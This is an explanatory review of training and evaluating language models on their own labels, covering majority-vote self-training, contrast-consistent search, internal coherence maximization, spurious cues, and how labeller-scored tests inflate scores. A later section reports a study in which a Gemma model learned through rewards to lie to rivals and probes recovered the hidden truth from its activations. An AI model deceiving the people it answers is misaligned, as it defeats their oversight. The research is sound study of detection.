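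Specialised training seems to matter more than size. The 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model improved on all six benchmarks, while the general model of the same size improved on only three. In longer runs, Rahman and colleagues found that majority votes worked only for the mathematics-specialised model. They also got Llama-3.2-3B to learn from majority votes by first training it on 43,500 worked solutions that included the reasoning. Training it on the same problems with only the final solutions did not have this effect. The gains were larger when they also trained the model on a large collection of mathematical text beforehand.

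Several results apart from Yang and colleagues' three tests suggest that a task must be within the model's reach for training on majority answers to work well. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), 30 steps of TTRL raised a Qwen model from 54.2% to 70.5% on MATH-500, but only from 2.2% to 5.2% on SynLogic, a set of logic problems. Shafayat and colleagues trained their model on only the third of the DAPO problems where its votes agreed most, and it completed three passes through them without collapsing. Choosing problems this way requires no gold labels.

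Training on a small set of questions may limit the damage, but the model can still collapse. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, accuracy levelled off and stayed high. They suggest that the model soon settled on one answer to each problem, after which training no longer pushed it to change. The model that collapsed on AIME 2025 also trained on only 30 problems, but almost none of its majority answers were correct.

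Batch size might matter too. Wilson and colleagues estimate that, for Qwen3-4B-Base, useful pushes begin to dominate in batches of more than about 40 to 50 questions. They used batches of 256. Shafayat and colleagues used batches of 16, and no one has tested whether a larger batch would have prevented the collapse they saw. Rahman and colleagues' models collapsed with batches of 64, so a moderately large batch is probably not enough.

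The evidence conflicts on whether to update the labels during training. When Shafayat and colleagues took all their labels from the original model's votes and never changed them, training became much more stable and accuracy was about as good. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but provided far less of the useful update. Fixed labels may therefore make learning slower but more stable, which could be worthwhile in a long run. They cannot correct the original model's wrong majorities, but they stop an answer like 0 from winning more votes over time.

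Deciding when to stop training is easier with some gold labels. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, and used the gold labels for those problems to decide when to stop. Accuracy on the other tests was close to its best at that point. The sudden jump in reward would be a less useful signal, because it came when accuracy was already falling. On AIME 2025, where agreement climbed steadily, there was no such jump.

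## Why consistent labels may track the wrong feature

A majority vote compares several answers to one question. Other methods compare labels for different statements and choose a consistent set. If a model labels both "this message is a complaint" and "this message is not a complaint" as true, one of the labels must be wrong, and the method can detect this without a gold label. Such checks are meant to rule out most incorrect sets of labels, but a set that follows the "Ref:" prefix can still pass.

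### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to recover what a model has learned about the truth even when its written answers are wrong. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the model's activations, which are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes a text. The model's weights stay the same. The method has four steps:

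1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No".
2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations at the last word.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the most obvious difference between the two texts would be their last word.
4. Train a probe, which is a small classifier, to turn each activation into a probability that the text is true.

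Step 4 uses no gold labels. Instead, training reduces this loss:

CCS loss = (1/n) Σᵢ { [pᵢ⁺ − (1 − pᵢ⁻)]² + min(pᵢ⁺, pᵢ⁻)² }

Here n is the number of questions, and pᵢ⁺ and pᵢ⁻ are the probabilities for the "Yes" and "No" versions of question i. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add to 1. The second term is small when at least one of them is close to 0, which stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for every question. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, while 1 and 0 give a loss of zero.

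Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers averaged 67.2% after a correction for favouring one answer, and a probe trained on gold labels averaged 83.7%. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS rose slightly, to 83.8%. The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading was more accurate.

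They argued that CCS works because few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy these conditions.

### Any yes-or-no feature can pass

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this argument fails for the loss itself. For any feature h that equals 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a first term of [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The second term, the square of the smaller of h and 1 − h, is also 0. The loss is therefore at its minimum, whatever h represents.

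For the question "Is this message a complaint?", a probe for unhappy customers and a probe for the "Ref:" prefix would give these probabilities:

| Message | Unhappiness probe: p⁺, p⁻ | "Ref:" probe: p⁺, p⁻ | Loss for either probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ref: my parcel never arrived | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Are you open on Sundays? | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Ref: thanks for the quick refund | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |

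The "Ref:" probe is wrong about the last message, but its two answers are still opposite and confident.

A second proof, which uses a slightly corrected version of the loss, covers probes that output probabilities between 0 and 1. If we replace each of a probe's probabilities p with 1 − p wherever the probe disagrees with the feature h, the probe will agree with h and its loss won't change.

These proofs show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. A simple probe may be unable to compute some features from the activations. The feature it learns depends on how prominent each one is in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding a feature of their own.

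"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on film reviews, using Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone agrees with, and each review was followed by "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. Without Alice, CCS probes distinguished positive from negative reviews well. With her, they accurately predicted her opinion but not the review's sentiment. A probe trained on gold labels still worked well, so the activations contained the right information. In a simpler version, each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", and accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing.

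Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may not have represented Alice's opinion as such, but only whether the word after "Alice thinks" matched the last word of the text. Either way, its output didn't depend on the review. The effect was weaker in a model trained to follow instructions, and became clear only when the text repeated Alice's opinion several times.

The consistency condition may account for little of CCS's success. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the activations vary most, with no condition about truth. Yet its predictions agreed with those of CCS more often than the two methods' accuracies alone would explain.

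### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to solve this problem with a stricter requirement. In their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), the model must also be able to predict each label from all the others. ICM gives a set of labelled examples D the score

U(D) = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

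where yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ and α sets how much predictability counts. To measure the probability P, Wen and colleagues put the other examples and their labels into the model's prompt. The contradictions come from simple rules, such as that response A can't be better than response B if B is better than A.

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

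1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. Pick an example, which may already have a label, and give it the label that the model considers most likely in view of the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, change the labels involved to the consistent combination with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If it falls, keep the change only with a certain probability, which shrinks as the search goes on.

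With their settings, a change that lowers the score by 2 has an 82% chance of being accepted at the first step and about 27% after 256 steps. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a poor start.

Wen and colleagues then used the labels to prompt or fine-tune the same Llama model that had produced them. They used the 8-billion-parameter version for mathematics and the 70-billion version for the other tasks:

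| Task | CCS | ICM | Labels from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (gold) |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (gold) |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person per example) |
| Which blog post did a man write? | not measured | 79.7% | 80.5% (gold) |

They also applied a version of ICM to Claude 4 Sonnet. This version is a form of self-training: it split the examples into groups, trained the model on all but one, relabelled the one left out, and repeated the process. They used the labels to train a reward model, then used the reward model to train an assistant. On average, this assistant scored about as well as one based on high-quality human labels, but it did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

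Some of these results may not be reliable. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran the published ICM code with the original settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. They also noticed that the consistency rule for TruthfulQA relied on knowing which answers share a gold label. If one answer to a question is obviously false, the rule can reveal the labels of the others, so the 90.9% may be too high.

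### Labels that follow one concept

Wen and colleagues asked whether ICM did well only because the models tolerate wrong labels. They changed some gold labels at random until the set was only as accurate as ICM's labels. ICM's labels worked substantially better than the altered ones as examples in a prompt.

This seems to conflict with Khan and Misri's result that systematic errors do more harm than random ones. One possible explanation is that examples in a prompt mainly indicate which concept the model should apply, and labels that all follow one concept indicate it more clearly than labels with random exceptions. If so, labels that consistently follow the wrong concept would steer the model towards it just as clearly.

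ICM can prefer the intended concept only through the model's own predictions. Suppose the model can infer each label for 100 messages with 90% probability when the labels mark unhappiness, and with 99% probability when they mark the presence of "Ref:". The log probabilities sum to −10.5 and −1.0, respectively. Neither set of labels contains a contradiction, so the "Ref:" labels score higher.

The opposite problem occurs when the model wouldn't think of applying the intended concept. Wen and colleagues built pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and they defined that poem as the better one. They told the model only to judge which poem was better. As they expected, ICM did no better than guessing, because a model's idea of a good poem has little to do with the sun. They describe such a concept as not "salient" to the model. They made this test impossible on purpose, but a company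 can create the same situation by accident if it defines a complaint in an unusual way.

### Bootstrapped few-shot labelling

Shrivastava and colleagues found that a much simpler method, bootstrapped few-shot labelling, did nearly as well as ICM on several of these tasks. The model first labels examples without help. It then labels the data again, with eight of these labelled examples in each prompt. In the final round, each prompt contains 32 or 128 examples with the new labels.

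This method needs no explicit coherence score. The labels may still become easier to predict from one another because the model conditions on earlier labels when it generates new ones. Two rounds were usually enough, and further rounds added at most a point or two.

On Alpaca, however, even random labels in the prompt worked about as well as gold ones. The examples seem to have helped mostly by showing the model what kind of task it was, so a high score there is weak evidence that the labels are good. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that scoring close to gold labels on such datasets is not a very demanding test.

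They also fine-tuned models on their own labels. With the full training sets for GSM8K and Alpaca, which are more than ten times larger, gold labels raised accuracy by about 10 points, while the model's own labels mostly didn't improve it. When the model kept relabelling the data during training, accuracy sometimes collapsed to 50–55% within two passes. Keeping the labels fixed prevented the collapse, as it did in Shafayat and colleagues' experiments with majority votes.

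### Why coherence can still favour the truth

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defends these methods against the objection that a conspiracy theory can be coherent too. It defines coherence as the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to all its answers together. A pretrained model was trained on an enormous amount of text, much of it accurate. A set of false answers may be self-consistent but still conflict with what the model has learned, which makes the set less coherent.

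One of their experiments supports this. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to mathematics problems and, on request, deliberately wrong but convincing ones. A small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it saw each solution alone. But honest solutions to related problems made one another more predictable than deceptive ones did, so a measure of coherence identified the honest solutions better. Naturally occurring mistakes might be harder to detect than these deliberate ones.

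Too much coherence can also lower accuracy. Qiu and colleagues had a small Llama model answer 100 GSM8K questions repeatedly, with some of its own earlier answers in the prompt each time. Over 40 rounds, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. The best round in each run averaged 45.9%, so runs ended about ten points below their peak on average.

The case for trusting consistent labels depends on whether training has made the intended labels more predictable to the model than the alternatives. That is plausible for arithmetic, but less certain for common misconceptions or when another feature of the text stands out more than whether it is true.

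### When another feature stands out more

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens in that case. It used Llama 3.1 8B to compare zero-shot prompts, bootstrapped few-shot labelling, CCS, PCA and several other methods. It tested bootstrapping instead of ICM, as an alternative that needs less compute and has similar accuracy.

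In the mathematics task, the model saw one correct and one incorrect solution to each GSM8K problem and was asked which was more correct. A cue was added to one of the two at random, so it carried no information about the right answer. In the agreement version, the prompt included a statement that a professor had reached the same answer as one of the solutions. The other versions added punctuation marks or changed the tense.

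Two further tasks used features already in the data. One dataset contained political statements labeled separately for factual accuracy and political leaning, which were uncorrelated. The other contained online comments that could be toxic, sexually explicit or both.

| Task | Distracting feature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the correct solution | A professor agrees | Most methods lost over 10 points |
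| Choose the correct solution | Extra punctuation | Most methods stayed within 5 points |
| Choose the correct solution | Past or future tense | Most methods stayed within 2 points |
| Is the statement factually correct? | Political leaning | All methods except PCA ensembles followed leaning more than accuracy |
| Is the comment sexually explicit? | Toxicity | All methods except bootstrapped prompting followed toxicity about as much as explicitness, or more |

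The prompts for the last two tasks clearly named the intended concept, so clear instructions were not enough. When the prompts asked for political leaning or toxicity instead, the methods did well. Canavan and colleagues attribute the pattern to salience, which fits the results, but they inferred which features were salient from those same results and did not measure salience separately.

If anything, the tests favored the unsupervised probes, because Canavan and colleagues used gold labels to decide which end of each probe meant "true", which would be impossible in an application without them. They also did not fine-tune any model on the probes' labels, so the experiments show that the labels follow the wrong feature but not that training on those labels would strengthen it.

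The model can produce consistent labels even where no correct ones exist. In another test, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with opinions on political questions that have no objective answer. Their summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), reports that bootstrapped few-shot labelling ended up marking all politically liberal answers as correct.

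### Ensembles and easy labelled data

Canavan and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first was an ensemble that combined the scores of 128 or 256 probes, in the hope that some of them tracked the right concept. The probes were either random directions or the main directions found by PCA. In one version, the researchers went through the probes one at a time and reversed any that disagreed with the ensemble so far on more than half of the examples.

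The other remedy was to add gold labels from an easier task, judging statements about which of two numbers is larger. One method trained a probe on both these labels and the CCS loss. Another used the labels to weight an ensemble of probes, giving more weight to those that did well on the number comparisons.

Both remedies helped only partly. PCA ensembles tracked factual accuracy on the political statements but did not avoid the toxicity cue in the comments. No method was reliable across all the tests. An earlier proposal, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), sorts the activations into clusters and normalises each cluster separately to remove distracting features. It did not appreciably improve CCS or PCA when the professor cue was present.

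Easy labels can rule out a shortcut only if the shortcut gives wrong answers on the easy task. For example, statements about numbers have no political leaning, so a probe that tracks truth in numerical statements and leaning in political statements can get every easy label right. An ensemble that relies on agreement can also fail, because most of its probes may follow the same wrong feature.

Easy labels were more useful in a test of distinguishing malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones, where 99% or 100% of the unlabelled training sequences were safe. With Llama 3.1 70B, a probe trained only on the number statements ranked a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one 87% of the time, while no other method exceeded 75%. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the figure for the same approach was only 67%.

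### What a consistency check can establish

A contradiction proves that at least one label is wrong. If the company compares 1,000 separate pairs of opposite claims and finds 60 contradictions, it has at least 60 wrong labels. There could be many more, because the other 940 pairs could all have their labels reversed without producing a contradiction. Repairing the 60 contradictions removes this evidence of error, but the labels may still depend on the same shortcut.

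For example, Wen and colleagues hired people to guess the gender of blog authors. The labels were perfectly consistent, but only 53.8% of those on the training examples were correct, compared with 50% for random guessing.

A consistency check can exclude some shortcuts but not others. If a model always prefers whichever response comes first, its labels will contradict each other when the order changes, which breaks the rule that A and B can't both be better. A model that always prefers the response a professor agrees with will pass, because it picks the same response in either order.

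How much a pass should change a developer's mind depends on which rules could have produced it:

odds after passing = odds before × P(pass if the labels follow the intended rule) / P(pass if they follow the shortcut)

Suppose the company thinks its labels are three times as likely to follow unhappiness as to follow "Ref:". If both rules always pass, the odds are still 3 to 1 afterwards, even if the company checks a million more messages. If the shortcut would fail half the time, a pass raises the odds to 6 to 1. Passing is therefore evidence against shortcuts that would probably have failed, but not against one that satisfies the same conditions as the intended concept.

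## Why test scores can rise while the model gets worse

An ordinary test can fail to reveal a shortcut if its examples resemble the training examples. If every "Ref:" message in the company's test set is a complaint, a model that relies only on the prefix can score 100%. Another round of self-training may then raise the score by making the model rely more on the prefix.

### Two explanations for a perfect score

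In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu studied this problem with a game. A language model's prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and either an ally or a rival asks for it. To play well, the model must give an ally the secret bit and a rival the opposite bit. Jayabahu trained probes to read the secret bit from the model's activations. A probe trained only on ally trials could be tracking either the secret bit or the answer the game calls for, because the two are always the same on those trials (perfect aliasing). On rival trials, they are always opposite.

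Jayabahu scored the probes by AUROC, which here is the chance that a probe ranks a random trial with a secret bit of 1 above a random trial with a 0. Guessing gives 0.5. One model, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma, had learned through rewards to lie to every rival. Probes trained on ally trials averaged 0.006 on rival trials over three versions of this model, while probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000. The score near zero means that the ally-trained probes ranked the rival trials almost exactly backwards, as a probe for the prescribed answer would.

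The better probes also had about twice as many training examples, roughly 700 instead of 350, and half of these were labelled rival trials. The comparison therefore shows that the truth could still be read from the activations, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. Aliasing also doesn't always lead a probe to the wrong rule. Ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret bit was.

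Testing on more ally trials would not have helped. In another experiment, Jayabahu compared two probes that were both right on every held-out ally trial. On the same set of rival trials, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. The study shows how a test can fail to distinguish two rules. It does not show that training strengthens the wrong rule, because nobody trained a model on these probes' outputs.

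### Instructions with two readings

Aliasing can begin with the instructions. *NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026) gives the example of a model told to label comments as toxic or safe, but not told whether sarcastic attacks count as toxic. The model may settle on one reading, and you can't tell from its labels whether its developers meant that one.

Suppose two readings give different labels on a share D of all messages. A classifier can match at most one reading on each of those messages, so

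error under reading 1 + error under reading 2 ≥ D

and the larger of the two errors is at least D/2. The labeller sees only the instructions, so it would produce the same labels whichever reading the company had in mind. A student trained on them therefore cannot find out which reading to follow, even with ten million labels. If sarcastic messages make up 10% of the archive and the instructions do not cover them, every possible student has an error rate of at least 5% under one of the readings.

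If the same labeller produces both the training labels and the test labels, the test doesn't count the labeller's mistakes as errors. Suppose an instruction can be read two ways, and the labeller chooses the reading the company didn't mean. A student model that copies the labeller perfectly will score 100%, even if 10% of its answers are wrong.

Anahtarci estimated the minimum error for a small Qwen model that judged 100 comments. The model gave both labels a probability of at least 20% on 29 of them. After subtracting 12.2 points for sampling error and halving the result, Anahtarci obtained a minimum of 8.4%. But rewording the instructions reduced the estimate to zero because the model then put nearly all its probability on one label, even though the task may have been just as ambiguous. The method measures how uncertain one model is under one prompt, and Anahtarci's attempt to connect this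 to two written interpretations of the task failed. The D/2 argument does not depend on this estimate.

### Partial matches and "get_data"

Some tests award partial credit, which can favour a generic answer. Koller and Schmidt (2026), in *REFORGE*, asked seven language models to name functions in programs without their original names. They counted exact matches and also calculated token F1, which compares the words in two names. Precision is the share of the predicted words that appear in the true name, recall is the share of the true name's words that appear in the prediction, and

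F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the prediction "get_data" and the true name "get_size", precision and recall are both one half, so F1 is 0.5.

Suppose a test contains 100 functions with two-word names. Of these names, 60 contain "get", but none is "get_data", and none of the other 40 contains "data". A model that always answers "get_data" gets 60 partial matches and no exact ones. An earlier model that based its answer on each function might have had 12 exact and 28 partial matches.

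The result changes again if the labelling model wrote the reference names. Suppose 60 of its names also contain "get", and it used "get_data" for 20 of them:

| Model under test | Who wrote the reference names | Exact matches | Partial matches | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | Programmers | 12 | 28 | 0.26 |
| Always "get_data" | Programmers | 0 | 60 | 0.30 |
| Always "get_data" | The labelling model | 20 | 40 | 0.40 |

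The useless model has a higher F1 than the earlier one when scored against the programmers' names, and only the exact matches reveal the problem. When scored against the labelling model's names, it gets 20 exact matches too. Self-training could produce this pattern if a common name becomes more frequent in each round, as "buffer" might in the earlier example of variable names, and the gain in F1 would then look like progress.

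A developer can detect this by scoring the most common answer as if it were a model. In Koller and Schmidt's test, the seven models had average F1 scores of 0.18 to 0.29 and exact matches on 1.9% to 7.1% of functions. These F1 scores are all below the 0.30 that "get_data" scores in the invented test, but the two tests use different sets of names, so the comparison doesn't show how a constant answer would have scored in Koller and Schmidt's test.

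Partial matching can also be too strict. One model called a function "matrix multiplication" when its true name was "mat_multiply", which scores zero because the names share no whole word. Koller and Schmidt therefore also scored the predictions by similarity of meaning. They estimate that about one in seven predictions with an F1 of zero was apt. However, random pairs of names had an average similarity of 0.53 on this scale, so a model with an average of 0.55 would have learned almost nothing.

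Koller and Schmidt also had each model generate three names per function and scored only the best one. This raised F1 for 13.6% to 26.7% of functions, depending on the model. But choosing the best name requires knowing the correct one. When they chose the model's most confident answer instead, the gain disappeared, because the models always listed that answer first.

### Test labels from the training labeller

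The "get_data" model benefited from a test whose reference answers contained the labeller's own habits. A short calculation shows how large this effect can be with two classes. Let a be the model's true accuracy and e the labeller's error rate. If their errors are unrelated, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If a labeller that is wrong 10% of the time supplies the labels for a two-class test, a model with 95% accuracy and errors independent of the labeller's will score 86% (85.5% where both are right and 0.5% where both are wrong). If further training makes the model copy the labeller exactly, its test score rises 14 points to 100%, while its true accuracy falls five points to 90%.

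*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in search engines. The study used the best 60 entries from a 2024 competition, for which both people and Umbrela, a language-model tool, had judged how relevant the documents were. On the original entries, Umbrela and the human judges disagreed about which of two systems was better for about 8% of pairs. Dietz and colleagues then used Umbrela's judgements both to reorder each system's results and to score the new rankings, and the disagreement rose to 18%.

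Twelve of the reordered systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 when Umbrela judged the results, but between 0.68 and 0.72 when humans did. The reordering had still improved the search results according to the human judges. Umbrela's judgements therefore helped build a better system, but they could no longer show how good the system was once it used them.

This experiment involved no training and only one round of reordering. Dietz and colleagues warn that repeated training on a model's judgements could amplify its biases, but they did not measure this. They suggest scoring each round on the same set of human-labelled examples, which the model never trains on. A steady fall in that score would be a warning, even if other scores rose.

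Test scores may still mislead when a different model labels the test set. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) compared how GPT-4, Llama and groups of people applied 20 possible labels to 200 quotations. Llama's average F1 was 0.44 against the human labels but 0.62 against GPT-4's. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the human labels, so the two models agreed more with each other than either did with people. A student model that had learned to label like Llama would probably score higher against GPT-4's labels than against human ones.

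Human review of a model's labels does not fully solve the problem either. The same study found that labels from people who had seen a model's suggestions also inflated models' measured performance. Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which people tended to accept a model's judgement even when it was clearly wrong. They recommend adding deliberate mistakes to the suggestions to see whether reviewers notice them.

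Developers sometimes accept the problem because human labels cost too much. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues against trusting model judges, yet one of its own benchmarks, on code quality, has human-based reference scores for only 15 of 54 folders. A model tuned to match the human scores rated the other 39. The paper acknowledges that most of this benchmark measures agreement with a model.

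*Knowing Before Saying* (2025) used a better arrangement, in which GPT-4o mini labelled the training data for one set of probes but people labelled the test data. The two sources agreed on 90.9% to 94.8% of the test labels, depending on the dataset. That is good enough for much training, but a three-point difference between two probes could easily come from the 5% to 9% of labels on which the sources disagreed.

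Model-written test labels are sometimes good enough for comparing classifiers. *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (2026) tested whether a classifier trained on artificial case notes could do nearly as well as one trained on real notes. With model-written test labels, the classifier trained on artificial notes reached 83% of the other's score. One of the researchers then labelled 250 of the test notes by hand without seeing the model's labels, and the figure was 84%. A weaker baseline came last with both sets of labels. The model-written labels were therefore good enough for this comparison, although the margin of error was about ten points in each direction.

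### What the labeller thinks the question is

The choice of labeller can also change a benchmark if labellers understand the task differently. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) collected 900 answers that three language models gave to factual questions. A person labelled each answer as correct or hallucinated (containing a false claim). Seven language models then labelled the same answers using short reference answers.

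One prompt told the models to look for claims that the reference did not support, and another told them to look for false claims. If the reference is only "Paris", an answer that correctly adds "the capital of France" fails under the first prompt and passes under the second. The table shows agreement with the human labels as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. The ranges cover the three models that wrote the answers.

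| Labelling model | Unsupported claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02 to 0.31 | 0.62 to 0.78 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19 to 0.53 | 0.63 to 0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69 to 0.74 | 0.71 to 0.76 |

Two people who independently labelled 300 of the answers reached 0.81. Valjakka and colleagues separately varied the length and structure of the prompts for GPT-5-mini and found that the definition mattered, not the amount of instruction. Comparing GPT-5.4 with Claude Opus 4.7 also shows that a more capable model does not necessarily infer the intended definition.

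In the worst case, under the first prompt, GPT-5.4 labelled 297 of one model's 300 answers as hallucinated, while the human annotator labelled 153. Like the "get_data" model, a detector could score almost perfectly here without examining a single example. If it flagged every answer, it would score 99% on the GPT-5.4 labels and 51% on the human ones.

### Gold, silver and bronze labels

Many datasets sort their labels into tiers, often called gold, silver and bronze, according to how much the datasets' makers trust them. These names have no fixed meanings. *HERO* (Ruan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses "silver" for labels from less expert people or from models. In Koller and Schmidt's data, programmers chose all the names used as labels, and the tiers describe how reliably Koller and Schmidt's software matched each name to a function. A function had to pass eight checks to be rated gold.

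Reporting scores by label tier helps show whether a conclusion depends on doubtful labels, but examples with trustworthy labels are often easier. Koller and Schmidt's models had an average F1 of 0.20 to 0.32 on gold functions, slightly higher than on all tiers together. The gold functions were simpler than the silver ones, so the higher scores may not be due to cleaner labels.

Keeping only trusted examples can even reverse a comparison. Suppose the company tests on 1,000 messages, of which 100 are sarcastic. Several labelling models disagree about 80 of the sarcastic ones, so the company drops those and keeps the other 920 as its trusted tier. Another round of self-training makes the classifier slightly better on ordinary messages and much worse on sarcastic ones:

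| Test messages | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 900 ordinary | 95% | 96% |
| 100 sarcastic | 20% | 5% |
| All 1,000 | 87.5% | 86.9% |
| Trusted tier (920) | 93.4% | 94.0% |

Every label in the trusted tier may be correct, but the classifier's score there rises because the tier contains few of the messages on which the classifier got worse.

Scores can also mislead when the test set changes between measurements. Compilers can rewrite a program to make it run faster, and in Koller and Schmidt's data this reduced the number of usable functions from 220 to 132. Average scores seemed to fall as the rewriting became heavier, but when they compared each surviving function with itself, the models' average F1 changed by only −0.006 to +0.033. The apparent decline came mostly from the change in which functions remained. The company could avoid this by scoring every round on the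 same messages, including those that are difficult for its latest labeller.

### Auditing a random sample

The most direct check on cheap labels is to have competent people relabel a random sample without seeing the original labels. If x of n labels are wrong, the estimated error rate is p = x/n, with a margin of error of about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If an audit of 90 labels finds 30 wrong, the estimated error rate is 33%, give or take about 10 percentage points. That is precise enough to show that the labels are unfit for a careful comparison. Halving the margin to 5 points would take roughly four times as many labels, or about 340.

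The sample must include labels that look correct. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) checked 12,726 labels about product descriptions with a panel of seven language models, each using three prompts. They accepted the original label if the panel's majority agreed with it, and an expert decided the other cases. They calculated that the panel was right 95.0% of the time, but they counted all 11,310 accepted labels as correct, although no person had checked them.

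An expert then audited 400 of the accepted labels and found 12 wrong (3.0%, with a 95% interval of 1.3% to 4.7%). After adjusting for the sample's make-up, Scarinci and colleagues estimate that 2.37% of all accepted labels are wrong, or about 268. Adding these to the panel's 630 known errors lowers its estimated accuracy from 95.0% to about 93%. The same correction lowers the original labels' accuracy from 92.6% to 90.5%.

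The audit found no errors among 100 labels on which all 21 judges agreed, though an error rate of up to about 3% would be compatible with that result. All 12 errors were among the 300 labels with a split vote. The panel also contained less independent evidence than its size suggests, since judges tended to make the same mistakes. With an average correlation of 0.36 between their errors, 21 judges are worth about

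21 / (1 + 20 × 0.36) = 2.6

independent votes. More judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.36, or 2.8, whereas the audit gained from every extra label.

If sarcastic messages make up 2% of the archive, a random audit of 90 labels will include only about two sarcastic messages. The company could audit 50 sarcastic messages separately and weight each group's error rate by its share of the archive. Suppose 40 of these 50 labels are wrong, compared with 5 of 90 ordinary ones. The overall error rate is then 0.02 × 80% + 0.98 × 5.6%, or about 7%, and the separate rates show that labels for sarcastic messages are wrong far more often. Developers can audit positive and negative pseudo-labels separately in the same way.

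Jayabahu's game shows why such splits matter. Two of the models lied to rivals on 47% and 54% of trials, which looks like random guessing. Jayabahu then separated the trials by the secret bit and found that each model always gave rivals the same answer, which happened to be false about half the time.

Auditors also make mistakes. In *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes*, the researcher who relabelled 250 notes unknowingly saw 25 of them twice and gave each the same label both times. This shows the researcher was consistent, but a second person might have consistently disagreed. Auditors should also follow a written definition, or they may settle on an unintended reading of the task, as a model would.

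### Combining a few gold labels with many cheap ones

A small audit can correct a score as well as check it. Suppose a company's classifier scores 92% on 10,000 test messages with cheap labels. The company obtains gold labels for a random 200 of these messages, and on those 200 the classifier scores 93% with the cheap labels and 85% with the gold ones. The cheap labels overstate its accuracy by about 8 points, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 messages is 92 − 8 = 84%.

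The cheap labels still help, because they reduce the effect of drawing an unusually easy or hard sample of 200 messages. How much they help depends on how closely they match the gold labels. If the two sets disagree on 20 of the 200 messages about whether the classifier was right, the 10,000 extra labels reduce the margin of error only modestly, from 5 points with the gold labels alone to about 4. However, the correction works even if the classifier has copied the labeller's mistakes, because the company measures the difference on that classifier's own answers.

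Ruan and colleagues developed a method for cases where there are no gold labels in the current round but some from earlier ones. They use the old gold labels to estimate two numbers for each labeller: its sensitivity α, which is how often it marks a truly good answer as good, and its specificity β, which is how often it marks a truly bad answer as bad. With one labeller, the estimated share of good answers is

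(share marked good + β − 1) / (α + β − 1)

Suppose a lenient labeller marks 70% of answers as good, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60. The estimated share of answers that are actually good is 0.30/0.55, or about 55%. A majority vote among several equally lenient labellers would not remove this bias. With several labellers, the method gives more weight to the reliable ones. It can also make the estimate less noisy by using features of the prompts, which the much larger historical data also contain.

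This approach assumes that a labeller's error rates stay the same from one evaluation to the next. A human annotator's error rates might, but a language model may be more lenient towards text like its own. Dietz and colleagues report that Valence, an AI coaching company, found that its model judge rated the coaching higher than human assessors did. If the judge's error rates were measured on an older coaching system, they could be wrong for a new one that writes more like the judge.

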